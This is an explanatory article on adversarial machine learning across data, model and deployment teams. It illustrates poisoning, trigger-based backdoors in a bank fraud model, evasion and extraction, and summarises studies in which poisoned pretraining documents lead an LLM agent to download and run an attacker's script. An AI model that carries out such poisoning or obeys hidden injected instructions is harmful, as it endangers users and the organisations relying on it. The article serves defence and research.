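# Communication gaps between machine learning pipeline teams and defence against attacks

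## What are the stages of a machine learning pipeline, and how can each be attacked?

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine learning model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples. To detect fraudulent payments, for instance, engineers use an algorithm to find patterns in many past payments instead of writing the rules themselves. Someone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the model's behaviour, and someone who can study the trained model's outputs may find inputs that it gets wrong.

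Organisations build machine learning models in a pipeline, a sequence of steps that runs from data collection and processing through training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring. In larger organisations, a data team gathers and prepares the data, a model team trains and evaluates the model, and a deployment team runs it in a product. A security team protects the organisation's systems as a whole, usually without training in machine learning. In a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of practitioners, found that such teams were isolated from one another. This matters because an attack can enter at one stage and do harm at another.

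### A fraud model from data to deployment

At a bank that wants to stop fraudulent transfers, the data team starts with the transaction records. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, uses records from an Italian bank. Each transfer has an amount, a time, a customer number, a receiving account, the internet address of the device and a session number, and one of the data sets holds 583,920 transfers by 53,823 customers. A single transfer reveals little, so the data team combines transfers into aggregated features, which are figures that summarise a customer's habits, such as the usual amount or the number of transfers in a week.

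Each record also needs a label, fraud or legitimate. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out that some labels come from human investigators and arrive late. Bank staff usually review only the transactions that the existing system has flagged, according to Paladini and colleagues, so a fraud the system misses can be recorded as a legitimate payment. The data team can see where the records came from and how they were labelled, but the labelled table it passes on may no longer show the history of each row.

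The model team chooses an algorithm, perhaps a neural network or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), and trains it by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimise a measure of error called the loss. The team then evaluates the model on part of the table that it kept out of training. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because frauds are rare, so a model that approved every payment would nearly always be right. Recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are frauds, are more useful. The team can inspect the parameters and test the model on any record, but it knows the bank's customers only through the table. It passes on a model file and the test results.

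The deployment team connects this file to the payment system. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in MLOps (shared practices and tools for automating model training, deployment and monitoring), describes a gate before release at which automated tests and human reviewers check the model. After release, the system computes the features of each new transfer, the model gives it a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (fraud), and the bank holds transfers above a chosen threshold for investigation. The deployment team sees live traffic, delays and the number of alarms, but may not see the training data or know what the model team assumed about them. Because customers' habits change, the bank retrains the model at intervals on recent transactions, so records from deployment return to the first stage as data.

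### Attacks on the model

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the official US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's aim, the parts of the system the attacker controls, and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

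Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the model learns. At the bank, a thief with access to a customer's account would make small transfers that resemble the customer's own, wait until the bank retrains its model on them as legitimate payments, and then raise the amounts. Paladini and colleagues simulated this by adding synthetic frauds to real transfers. Their attacker chose the number, amount and timing of the transfers, but the bank's system assigned the labels. When the attacker lacked full knowledge of the detector, the detector caught the attack between 55% and 91% of the time. The attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, long enough to take between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average.

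Lunghi and colleagues are more sceptical about poisoning in this field. They argue that a bank processes so many transactions a day that even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough to affect training, although they concede that a retrained model may give recent data disproportionate weight. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the simulated thief only had to change how the model treated a few chosen victims. But the thief also had a data set of real bank transfers to practise on, an assumption that Paladini and colleagues themselves call difficult to satisfy.

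A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Let f be a model trained on clean data, f* the model with the backdoor, and T the operation that adds the trigger to an input x. The attacker wants two things, which *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models for tabular data, sets out formally:

- f*(T(x)) = y for every x, where y is the answer of the attacker's choice;
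- f*(x) ≈ f(x) for every x without the trigger.

Someone who can edit the fraud model's training table could add fraudulent transfers that share an unusual combination of values, such as a particular number of cents and a particular receiving bank, and label them legitimate. The trained model would then pass any transfer with that combination, which is called the trigger. A normal evaluation misses the problem because most held-out records don't contain the trigger, and any that do have a false label that matches the model's wrong answer.

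Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed model makes a mistake. A thief evades a fraud model by choosing the time and amount of a fraudulent transfer to resemble the victim's ordinary spending. This is harder than evading an image classifier, where the attacker can change pixels directly. The bank's system combines the raw transfer with the account's history, so the thief has to find a transfer that still looks ordinary after that step. Lunghi and colleagues consider such transfers extremely hard and sometimes impossible to find, but they treat evasion as the critical risk for fraud detection.

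The attacker described by Paladini and colleagues gets around this difficulty with a stand-in model. The attacker drafts a transfer and scores it on the stand-in. If the score is too high, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, until the transfer passes or the sum is no longer worth stealing. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

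An attacker can query a model to copy it, which is called extraction, or to learn about its training data, which is called inference. A gang with a stock of stolen cards might extract the bank's fraud model by making many payments, noting which ones pass, and training its own copy on the results. The gang could use the copy to rehearse evasion even if its parameters differed from the original's. In an inference attack, someone with access to the model's scores might work out whether a particular customer's transactions were in the training data. Because training minimises the loss on the training records, one simple method is to compute the loss on the customer's record and guess that the record was among them if the loss falls below a threshold. A cardholder normally sees only whether a payment goes through, so inference is probably a smaller worry for this bank than for a company that sells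 access to detailed scores. Vassilev and colleagues class extraction and inference as privacy attacks, while Mink and colleagues call them exploratory attacks.

### Why ordinary security does not stop these attacks

Passwords, access control and network protection limit who can use a system and how they reach it, but they do not prevent a permitted input from misleading a model. A transfer from a customer's account that is correctly formatted and within the daily limit will pass the login system and the firewall, but neither affects which side of the model's threshold it falls on. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that exist for normal use.

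The thief stole a customer's credentials, so ordinary security did fail on the customer's side, but nobody broke into the bank's training data or model. Other cases involve no theft. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to poison its spam filter, and anyone is allowed to send an email. Engineers can't simply patch such a weakness as they would a programming error, because it lies in the pattern the model has learned.

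Everything around the model still needs ordinary security. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force security group on widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. Strict limits on who can change what, and logs of who made each change, directly address such attacks, as well as the insider who edits the bank's training table.

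### Defences at each stage

The defences at the data stage are source checks and filtering. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* advise organisations to verify third-party data, vet the people who label it and, where vetting is not feasible, split the data so that no one labeller has access to the whole set. They also recommend version control, which lets a team return to an earlier, clean copy. Filtering means searching the table for poisoned records. One early method drops a record if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy; others look for outliers. This is a weak defence for the bank because the thief designs the transfers to look like the victim's own, which is why Paladini and colleagues describe them as inliers. The National Cyber Security Centre would use such techniques on untrusted data only as a last resort, because they have mostly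 been tested in academia.

Robust training changes how the model learns. A team can train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, which limits the damage a few poisoned records can do. It can also use adversarial training, which adds attack examples with their correct labels to the training set. Paladini and colleagues adapted adversarial training to bank fraud detection. They altered randomly chosen legitimate transfers as a thief would, kept those that a first version of the detector missed, and retrained the detector with these labelled as frauds. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and in worse cases cut the average stolen amount by between 32% and 96%. It also raised false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model, and each false positive puts an honest customer's payment on hold.

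Privacy-preserving training addresses inference attacks. Its main form, differential privacy, limits how much any single record can influence the result. In the basic definition, if two data sets differ in one record, the probability of any given outcome may differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Teams typically achieve this by capping each record's effect on training and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Organisations are therefore tempted to choose a large ε. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US Census release, which used an ε of 19.61, at which the formal factor exceeds 300 million. Differential privacy also does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the data but does not prevent copying of the model.

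Before release, the model team or a separate group can carry out an adversarial evaluation, in which they attack the model and measure how often they succeed. A weak attack can make the model seem more secure than it is. Vassilev and colleagues describe one project in which researchers tailored their attacks to 13 published defences and circumvented all of them. Evaluators can also inspect a model for backdoors, for instance by searching for a small change to the input that reliably forces one answer. Most of these methods come from work on image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern, so their value for a table of bank transfers is less certain.

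The deployment team applies the remaining defences:

- Input checks reject or clean unusual inputs before they reach the model.
- Limits on output give the user a plain yes or no and keep the score back.
- Query limits slow down anyone who sends inputs at an abnormal rate.
- Monitoring and logs help staff to notice an attack and to investigate it afterwards.

Query limits must be tight to be useful, since recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The bank has an advantage because every query requires a transaction on a stolen card and may get the card blocked. However, a gang with enough cards could use each only once, and Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards a realistic attack would need. For retraining, the National Cyber Security Centre advises teams to treat the retrained model as a new one, whose updates may need tests as rigorous as those before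 the first release.

### Large language models

A large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, goes through similar stages, though different organisations often carry them out. Developers first collect text from the web, where an attacker can buy a domain that appears in a published list of training sources and replace its content. They then pretrain a general model on this text and fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, which an attacker can also poison. Once in use, the model may read documents and operate tools such as a web browser. It receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page can redirect what it does.

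## Why can one team not defend its own stage alone?

An attack on a machine learning model may enter at one stage of the pipeline, be easiest to stop at a second and do its damage at a third. Mink and colleagues give the backdoor as their example. It enters while the organisation collects data, someone has to stop it then or during model development, and the wrong classifications appear only in production. The people who see the damage had no hand in the stages where a defence was possible. Other attacks spread over the pipeline in different ways:

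| Attack | Where it enters | Where a team can stop it | Where the effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through training data | Data collection | Data checks, training, tests before release | Deployment, once someone uses the trigger |
| Evasion | Deployment | Training, input checks | Deployment |
| Extraction | Deployment | Limits on queries and output | Outside the organisation, or in later attacks on the same model |
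| Inference about training data | Deployment | Training, limits on output | Outside the organisation |

### A backdoor in the fraud model

In this invented example, a contractor who labels transfers for the bank also has permission to add rows to the training table, which holds 500,000 transfers. The contractor adds 300 that look like typical frauds, each a large sum sent at night from a new device, and marks them as legitimate. All 300 share a trigger, which is the combination of an amount ending in 37 cents and the same small receiving bank.

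The data team sees 300 rows from an approved source, with valid account numbers and plausible values. They make up 0.06% of the table. The team would wrongly assume that a label from an approved labeller reflects an investigation. Searching for odd-looking rows may not help much. *CatBack* tested two standard outlier detectors on a data set of about 26,000 rows, 520 of them poisoned. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN caught 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half of the clean data.

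The data team would do better to ask the deployment team whether the payment logs contain these 300 transfers. The logs don't, because the contractor made the transfers up. A more careful contractor would relabel real frauds, which do appear in the logs. The data team would then have to ask the bank's fraud investigators whether they ever cleared those transfers.

The model team receives a finished table. It can watch the error fall during training and see which features strongly affect the scores, and it might notice that the number of cents matters more than it should. But it would wrongly assume that the labels are sound because the data come from inside the bank. Several of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way about internal data, without knowing whether anyone had protected them. The model team could retrain the model without each source's rows in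 turn and compare the results. To divide the table that way, it would first need to ask the data team which rows came from which person and which are new since the last version.

The deployment team puts the model into service, and the contractor's accomplices start sending stolen money to the small bank in sums ending in 37 cents. The model gives these transfers low scores, so they pass. The team sees normal traffic and a normal number of alarms, since a working backdoor raises no alarms. Weeks later, customers report the thefts. The team should then ask the data team whether the training table contains transfers like the stolen ones, and how they are labelled. The search would turn up 300 fraud-like rows that one person had marked as legitimate, though nobody knew which combination to search for until the thefts. If the team instead makes the natural mistake of assuming that fraudsters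 have changed their habits, and retrains the model on the same table, the new model will have the same backdoor.

### Why average accuracy hides the backdoor

Let q be the share of test records that contain the trigger, a the model's accuracy on the other records and b its accuracy on those with the trigger. The accuracy that the model team reports is

accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b.

When q is tiny, b hardly matters. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 correctly labelled transfers, of which 500 are frauds, and a clean model catches 400 of them. One of those 400 carries the trigger. The backdoored model misses it but otherwise behaves the same. Accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points and recall falls from 80% to 79.8%, which could easily be put down to chance. Yet the attack success rate, the share of triggered frauds that get through, is 100%.

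Experiments on tabular data show the same pattern. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, poisoned four data sets, including one of loans. In one version of the attack, they set the three most influential features to their most common values. Each value was ordinary, but no clean record combined all three. With at most 3% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly every time in most settings. Accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model.

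A steady test score is compatible with a working backdoor, a failed one or no attack. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues added up to 1,000 poisoned claims to the 12,335 training records of a car insurance fraud model. Precision and recall stayed constant, but most of the backdoors failed. An attacker who supplies the model can also design it to pass the test. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes poisoned models of financial transactions whose predictions on held-out data match those of the genuine model.

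A better test is to change some fields in known frauds and check whether the score drops suddenly. The model team can run this test but needs to know which fields a thief can choose. The deployment team can tell it that a customer sets the amount and the receiving account but has no control over the account's history. If there are 100 possible cent values and 2,000 receiving banks, a computer can try all 200,000 pairs, but it couldn't try every combination of every field.

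The model team can also look for poisoned records in the model's internal calculations. Pleiter and colleagues tried three defences, and Spectral Signatures was the most successful. It examines the intermediate values that a network computes for each training record and looks for a group that differs from the rest, so it needs both the trained model and the training data. An attacker who knew about the defence could get around it in most cases.

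### Evasion, extraction and what one team can handle

An evasion attack enters and does its harm at the deployment stage, but the deployment team may need help recognising it. A thief without a stand-in model to practise on has to test payments on the live one. The deployment team would see a payment held, then a smaller one held, then an even smaller one approved, and might think a customer was correcting a mistake. The model team knows how much a lower amount changes the score but doesn't see the attempts. If the deployment team asked what a search for the model's threshold would look like in the logs, the model team could describe this sequence.

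A team can also be wrong about who the attacker is. One practitioner in the study by Mink and colleagues worked for a contractor that offered its models through an interface open to outside callers. A black-box attacker can construct adversarial examples (inputs altered for evasion) through such an interface alone, but the practitioner believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems before using them. Someone who ran the interface could have explained that outsiders had access, and someone who knew the attack could have explained that this access was enough.

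In an extraction attack, the deployment team sees many individually valid queries and may welcome the traffic as growth. The copy then appears somewhere the organisation can't observe. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with the help of repeated, unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. To set a query limit, the deployment team needs to know from the model team how many answers someone would need to train a usable copy.

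Still, one team can handle several attacks mostly alone:

- The deployment team can stop crude extraction by limiting queries and withholding scores.
- The model team can reduce inference about training data with differential privacy, if the bank accepts the loss of accuracy.
- The data team can reject rows from unknown sources and values outside the possible range. The latter would catch the simplest triggers that Pleiter and colleagues tested, which lay 10% beyond a feature's normal range.

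The remaining attacks are those in which every part looks normal to the team that handles it. Examples include the contractor's backdoor and an evasion attempt made up of ordinary payments.

### How little poisoned data an attack needs

The data team has a fair chance of noticing poisoning alone when it takes up a large share of the training data, but the amount an attacker needs varies greatly with the task. In the experiments by Kühlem and colleagues, adding a single record halved the amount that a health insurance model predicted for that record. The car insurance fraud model was much harder to fool. Most attacks took at least 200 identical copies of a poisoned claim, which a check for duplicates would remove. When the researchers varied the copies to make them less conspicuous, the attack mostly failed. Their most effective trigger included a misspelt car make, "Mecedes", which occurred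 only three times in the training data, so the model had few other examples of it to learn from.

For large language models, the main evidence is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a normal passage, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

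The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. A data team that tolerates a fixed, tiny percentage of unverified text is therefore using the wrong measure, at least for attacks of this kind.

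The study has clear limits. Making a model output gibberish does less harm than theft would, and the researchers chose this attack partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. In its account of the study, Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

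In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour through the whole pipeline. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like technical notes and stated as fact that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

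Right after pretraining, the backdoor rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which users give it tasks. The backdoor emerged after the first round of clean fine-tuning. By the end, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests. After pretraining, the largest one scored 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A team testing the pretrained model would have found almost nothing, and the team fine-tuning it would have had good reason to trust its own data.

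This harmful command took 100 million tokens of poison (0.1% of 100 billion), more than 200 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried a smaller dose of 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So the finding that about 250 documents are enough may not apply to theft or sabotage.

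Poisoning two stages can also be more effective than poisoning either one alone. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn first from example answers and then from preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. They tested a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. When only the example answers were poisoned, clean preference training brought the attack's success close to zero. When only the preference data were poisoned, 2% of the pairs had to be altered for the attack to work every time on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When 0.5% of the examples of refusal were poisoned as well, the attack nearly always worked with 1% of the pairs or less altered. Someone who checks each stage separately therefore underestimates the combined risk, which the researchers call the single-attacker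 illusion.

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether clean training removes a backdoor. A likely reason is that preference training directly discourages compliance with harmful requests, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the false statement about file paths. Either way, a team can't count on the next stage to remove a backdoor it passes on. But a later team can sometimes block the effect without knowing the cause. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which the deployment team could do without knowing about the poisoned documents.

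### Do real attackers have the access they need?

All these experiments begin with poison already in the data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have the access that published attacks require. The conditions for all six attacks it examined, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model stealing, occur in practice. But research often assumes that attackers control a larger share of the training data, or can send more queries, than companies allow. The paper adds that some attacks need only limited access, so the mismatch is no reason to ignore the threat.

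Kühlem and colleagues consider access to the training data the biggest obstacle for an attacker in insurance, because companies usually store such data securely. They note that a dishonest broker or a single local branch could still submit manipulated cases, which might end up in the next training set. The insurer's data preparation could then erase the trigger, for instance by dropping the column that contains it. Lunghi and colleagues have similar doubts about poisoning at banks. These obstacles make the contractor in the invented example a more plausible attacker than a stranger. A data team would also find an insider's few hundred poisoned rows the hardest kind to detect.

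For language models, access is easier because anyone can publish text on the web. Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how difficult that is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from a public web crawl and broke the problem into three steps:

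- 3.4% of the pages had comment sections.
- 71.9% of the comments inserted in a simulation survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplied together, these give about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program. Advertisements failed as a route because their content doesn't appear in the text that the crawler saves.

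That estimate may be optimistic for the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, some of which would have blocked an automated commenter. Their inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the 250 documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text. The effect on the finished model was also weak. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, increased by 19 percentage points how often a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred that company. Clean fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.6 points.

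The weakest part of the case for worrying about poisoning is the assumption that an attacker can get access to the training data, and how hard that is varies between organisations. The data team knows who can add rows, and the deployment team knows who can send inputs that later become training data. Neither team knows enough on its own to judge how exposed the model is.

### What separate warnings are worth together

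A weak warning sign can become strong evidence when other teams have seen signs of their own. In an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of being poisoned before anyone looks. The data team watches for a cluster of labels from one person, the model team for an odd weight on the number of cents, and the deployment team for a group of missed frauds that share a receiving bank. Each sign appears in 60% of poisoned cases and 5% of clean ones.

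A sign is thus 12 times as likely in a poisoned case as in a clean one (0.60 ÷ 0.05). By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds of poisoning by 12, provided that the signs are independent given the true state, which means that among poisoned models, and likewise among clean ones, one team's sign makes another's no more or less likely. The odds start at 1 to 99. One sign raises them to 12 to 99, a chance of about 11%. Two signs make them 144 to 99, and three make them 1,728 to 99. The starting chance depends on how easily an attacker could get in, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation for a bank with tighter control over its data:

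| Signs reported | Chance of poisoning, starting from 1% | Chance of poisoning, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 1% |
| Two | 59% | 13% |
| Three | 95% | 63% |

A team that sees one sign of poisoning and hears nothing from the other teams would be right to think its model is probably clean. If it is busy, it may reasonably do nothing. Three isolated teams could each reach that conclusion about the same model, even though their signs together would make poisoning almost certain.

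It also helps a team to know when the others have found nothing. If one team sees its sign but the other two look and don't see theirs, the chance that the model is poisoned falls from 11% to about 2%. Sharing results therefore saves work. Suppose a bank has 10,000 models, of which 100 are poisoned. If it investigated every sign, it would examine about 94 poisoned models and 1,410 clean ones. If it waited for two signs on the same model, it would examine about 65 poisoned models and 72 clean ones. It would miss 29 more attacks but investigate about 1,340 fewer clean models, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attack costs.

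The calculation changes if the signs are not independent. If a payment processor changes its data format, the data team might see strange rows, the model team strange weights and the deployment team strange scores, all without any attack. In the extreme case, where all three signs always appear together, the chance stays at 11%. In a milder case, a second sign might follow the first in 80% of poisoned cases and 50% of clean ones. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the two together give a chance of about 16%, instead of the 59% they would give if they were independent.

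The teams have to tell one another how they arrived at their warnings, as well as what they saw, to know which figure applies. If the model team tested only the rows that the data team had already flagged, its warning partly repeats the data team's, and the teams could not tell that from a count of alarms.

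## What happens when teams choose their defences separately?

Teams that don't share warnings may also not tell one another which defences they use. Some defences work by changing the model, so one team's defence can weaken another's. A team may also retrain or compress a model after another team has tested it, removing a protection that the test had confirmed.

### Adversarial training and watermarking

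A watermark helps an organisation prove that someone copied its model. One common kind is a harmless backdoor. The owner of a model that reads handwritten digits might add 100 pictures of clothes to the training data, each labelled with a random digit, and train the model until it has memorised the labels. A suspect model that gives the same answers for these pictures is probably a copy, because an unrelated model with ten possible labels would match only about 10 of the 100.

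Adversarial training pulls in the other direction. It teaches the model to give the same answer to an image and to all slightly altered versions of it, whereas a watermark needs arbitrary answers at a few isolated points. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, suspected that adversarial training would damage the watermark. They trained more than 1,000 models on three standard image sets: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The watermark survived, and the protection against evasion suffered instead:

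| Data set | Altered images classified correctly, adversarial training alone | The same, with a watermark added | Watermark answers reproduced, with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| FashionMNIST | 69% | 51% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 65% | 97% |

Szyller and Asokan counted a loss of more than 10 percentage points as a conflict, so the two defences conflict on two of the three datasets. They conjecture that the model represents the watermark images close to the ordinary ones, and that the random labels give an attacker a wrong answer that is easy to reach. Weakening either defence did not solve the problem. Training the watermark separately from the main task did not solve it either, as the FashionMNIST figure stayed at 51% and the CIFAR-10 figure rose only to 69%.

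Differential privacy damages the watermark because it limits the effect of each training record, while a watermark depends on a few records having a large effect. The share of watermark answers that the model reproduced fell from 97% to 36% on MNIST, from 99% to 30% on FashionMNIST and from 97% to 12% on CIFAR-10. An unrelated model that guessed at random would match 12 or more of 100 answers about 30% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 watermark is not useful evidence. It would match 30 or more only about twice in 100 million attempts, so the FashionMNIST watermark might still count as evidence.

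The experiments show that the methods conflict, but not that separate teams run into the conflict, because the same researchers applied both defences and measured both results. Szyller and Asokan describe a hypothetical case in which a company worried about evasion buys data that the seller has marked to trace its use, and a training service adds its own watermark to the model. Adversarial training conflicts with both the marking and the watermark. Judging by the figures, such a conflict could go unnoticed, because whoever added the watermark would retest it, find that it still worked and see no reason to warn anyone. Only someone who repeated the evasion test would discover the loss of protection.

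### Can a team predict a conflict?

Testing every combination is expensive, since 11 defences already make 55 pairs. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, looked for a common cause of the side effects that a defence has on other risks. They conjecture that the cause is overfitting (doing much better on the training data than on new data) and memorisation. They measure how far a model has memorised a record by the difference that the record makes to its own prediction:

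memorisation = P(correct answer if the record was in the training data) − P(correct answer if it was not).

A watermark needs a value close to 1 for its chosen records, but differential privacy pushes every record's value towards 0, so the conjecture explains that conflict well. It is less useful as a quick check, because someone first has to work out how each defence affects memorisation.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned the search for conflicts into a short procedure called Def\Con. For two defences applied one after the other, a practitioner asks:

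1. Do both act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If so, go to question 2, otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or the whole data set? If so, expect a conflict, because it will override the first. If it changes only some records or nothing, expect none.
3. Does the first defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark makes use of a backdoor? If not, expect no conflict.
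4. Does the second defence protect against that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, expect a conflict.

Def\Con gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs of defences that earlier studies had tested. The researchers then tried it on 30 new pairs, using FashionMNIST and UTKFace, a set of photographs of faces. It correctly identified all 22 pairs that worked together, but only five of the eight that conflicted. The average of those two rates, known as balanced accuracy, was 81%, and it rose to 86% when different settings removed one of the missed conflicts. A simpler rule, that defences conflict only if they act at the same stage, scored 36% and identified none of the eight conflicts.

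All of Def\Con's mistakes on the new pairs were judging defences compatible when they conflicted, which is more dangerous than the reverse. It can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. Duddu and colleagues attribute the conflict between watermarking and adversarial training to the training suppressing the watermark, but in the 2022 data the watermark was intact. A team that trusted this explanation would check the watermark and overlook the weaker protection against evasion. The procedure is also largely untested on tabular data, such as a bank's records. Only four of the researchers' 11 defences could be used on census records, which left two pairs to test, and Def\Con was right about both.

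Defences for language models often seem to have side effects. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models with defences against harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data, and measured whether each defence changed the risks it was not meant to address. The change was statistically significant in 77.1% of 166 comparisons, and usually for the worse. Simply asking the model questions did not reveal some of the increases in risk, but attacks designed to extract training data did. A team that checks another team's risk only superficially could therefore wrongly conclude that its own defence is harmless.

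### When the deployed model is not the one that was tested

After the model team approves a model, another team may fine-tune it on newer or more specialised data. Nothing in fine-tuning preserves the model's existing protection against attacks unless someone adds a term to the loss that rewards it.

The deployment team may also compress the model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation, for instance, rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. If a bank holds transfers with a fraud score of 0.5 or more, and rounding lowers one transfer's score from 0.502 to 0.497, that transfer now passes. Average accuracy hardly changes, because few honest customers' transfers score so close to the threshold. But a thief who looks for the largest sum that will pass ends up close to the threshold, where the earlier test results no longer hold.

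Pruning, another form of compression, removes parameters. Duddu and colleagues pruned models that had undergone adversarial training. The share of altered images that the models classified correctly fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on FashionMNIST, and from 37.4% to zero on UTKFace. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on FashionMNIST, and from 73.4% to 80.3% on UTKFace. A deployment team that looked only at ordinary accuracy would have thought the model had improved. The researchers were pruning to remove backdoors, though, and a team that pruned to save memory might remove different parameters. Quantisation might also do less damage, since it shifts parameters slightly rather than deleting them.

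Fine-tuning can be just as destructive. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned the last layers of watermarked models on a clean tenth of the training data. On FashionMNIST, the share of watermark answers that the model reproduced dropped from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the rate expected from guessing. The fine-tuning was again meant to remove backdoors, and it removed the owner's as effectively as it would an attacker's.

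Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, studied what happens when someone adds a second defence to a language model that already has one. They used six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and six defences, two each against harmful answers, leaks of private facts and stereotypes. This gave 144 ordered pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

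share reversed = (risk after the second defence − risk after the first) ÷ (risk at the start − risk after the first).

In 57 of the 144 cases, the second defence achieved its own aim but reversed part of the first one's benefit. The loss exceeded a tenth of the benefit in 31 of these. Because the researchers trained each combination only once, chance may account for some of the smaller losses. But adversarial training reversed between 19% and 72% of the benefit of an earlier defence against stereotypes, on all six models and with both stereotype defences.

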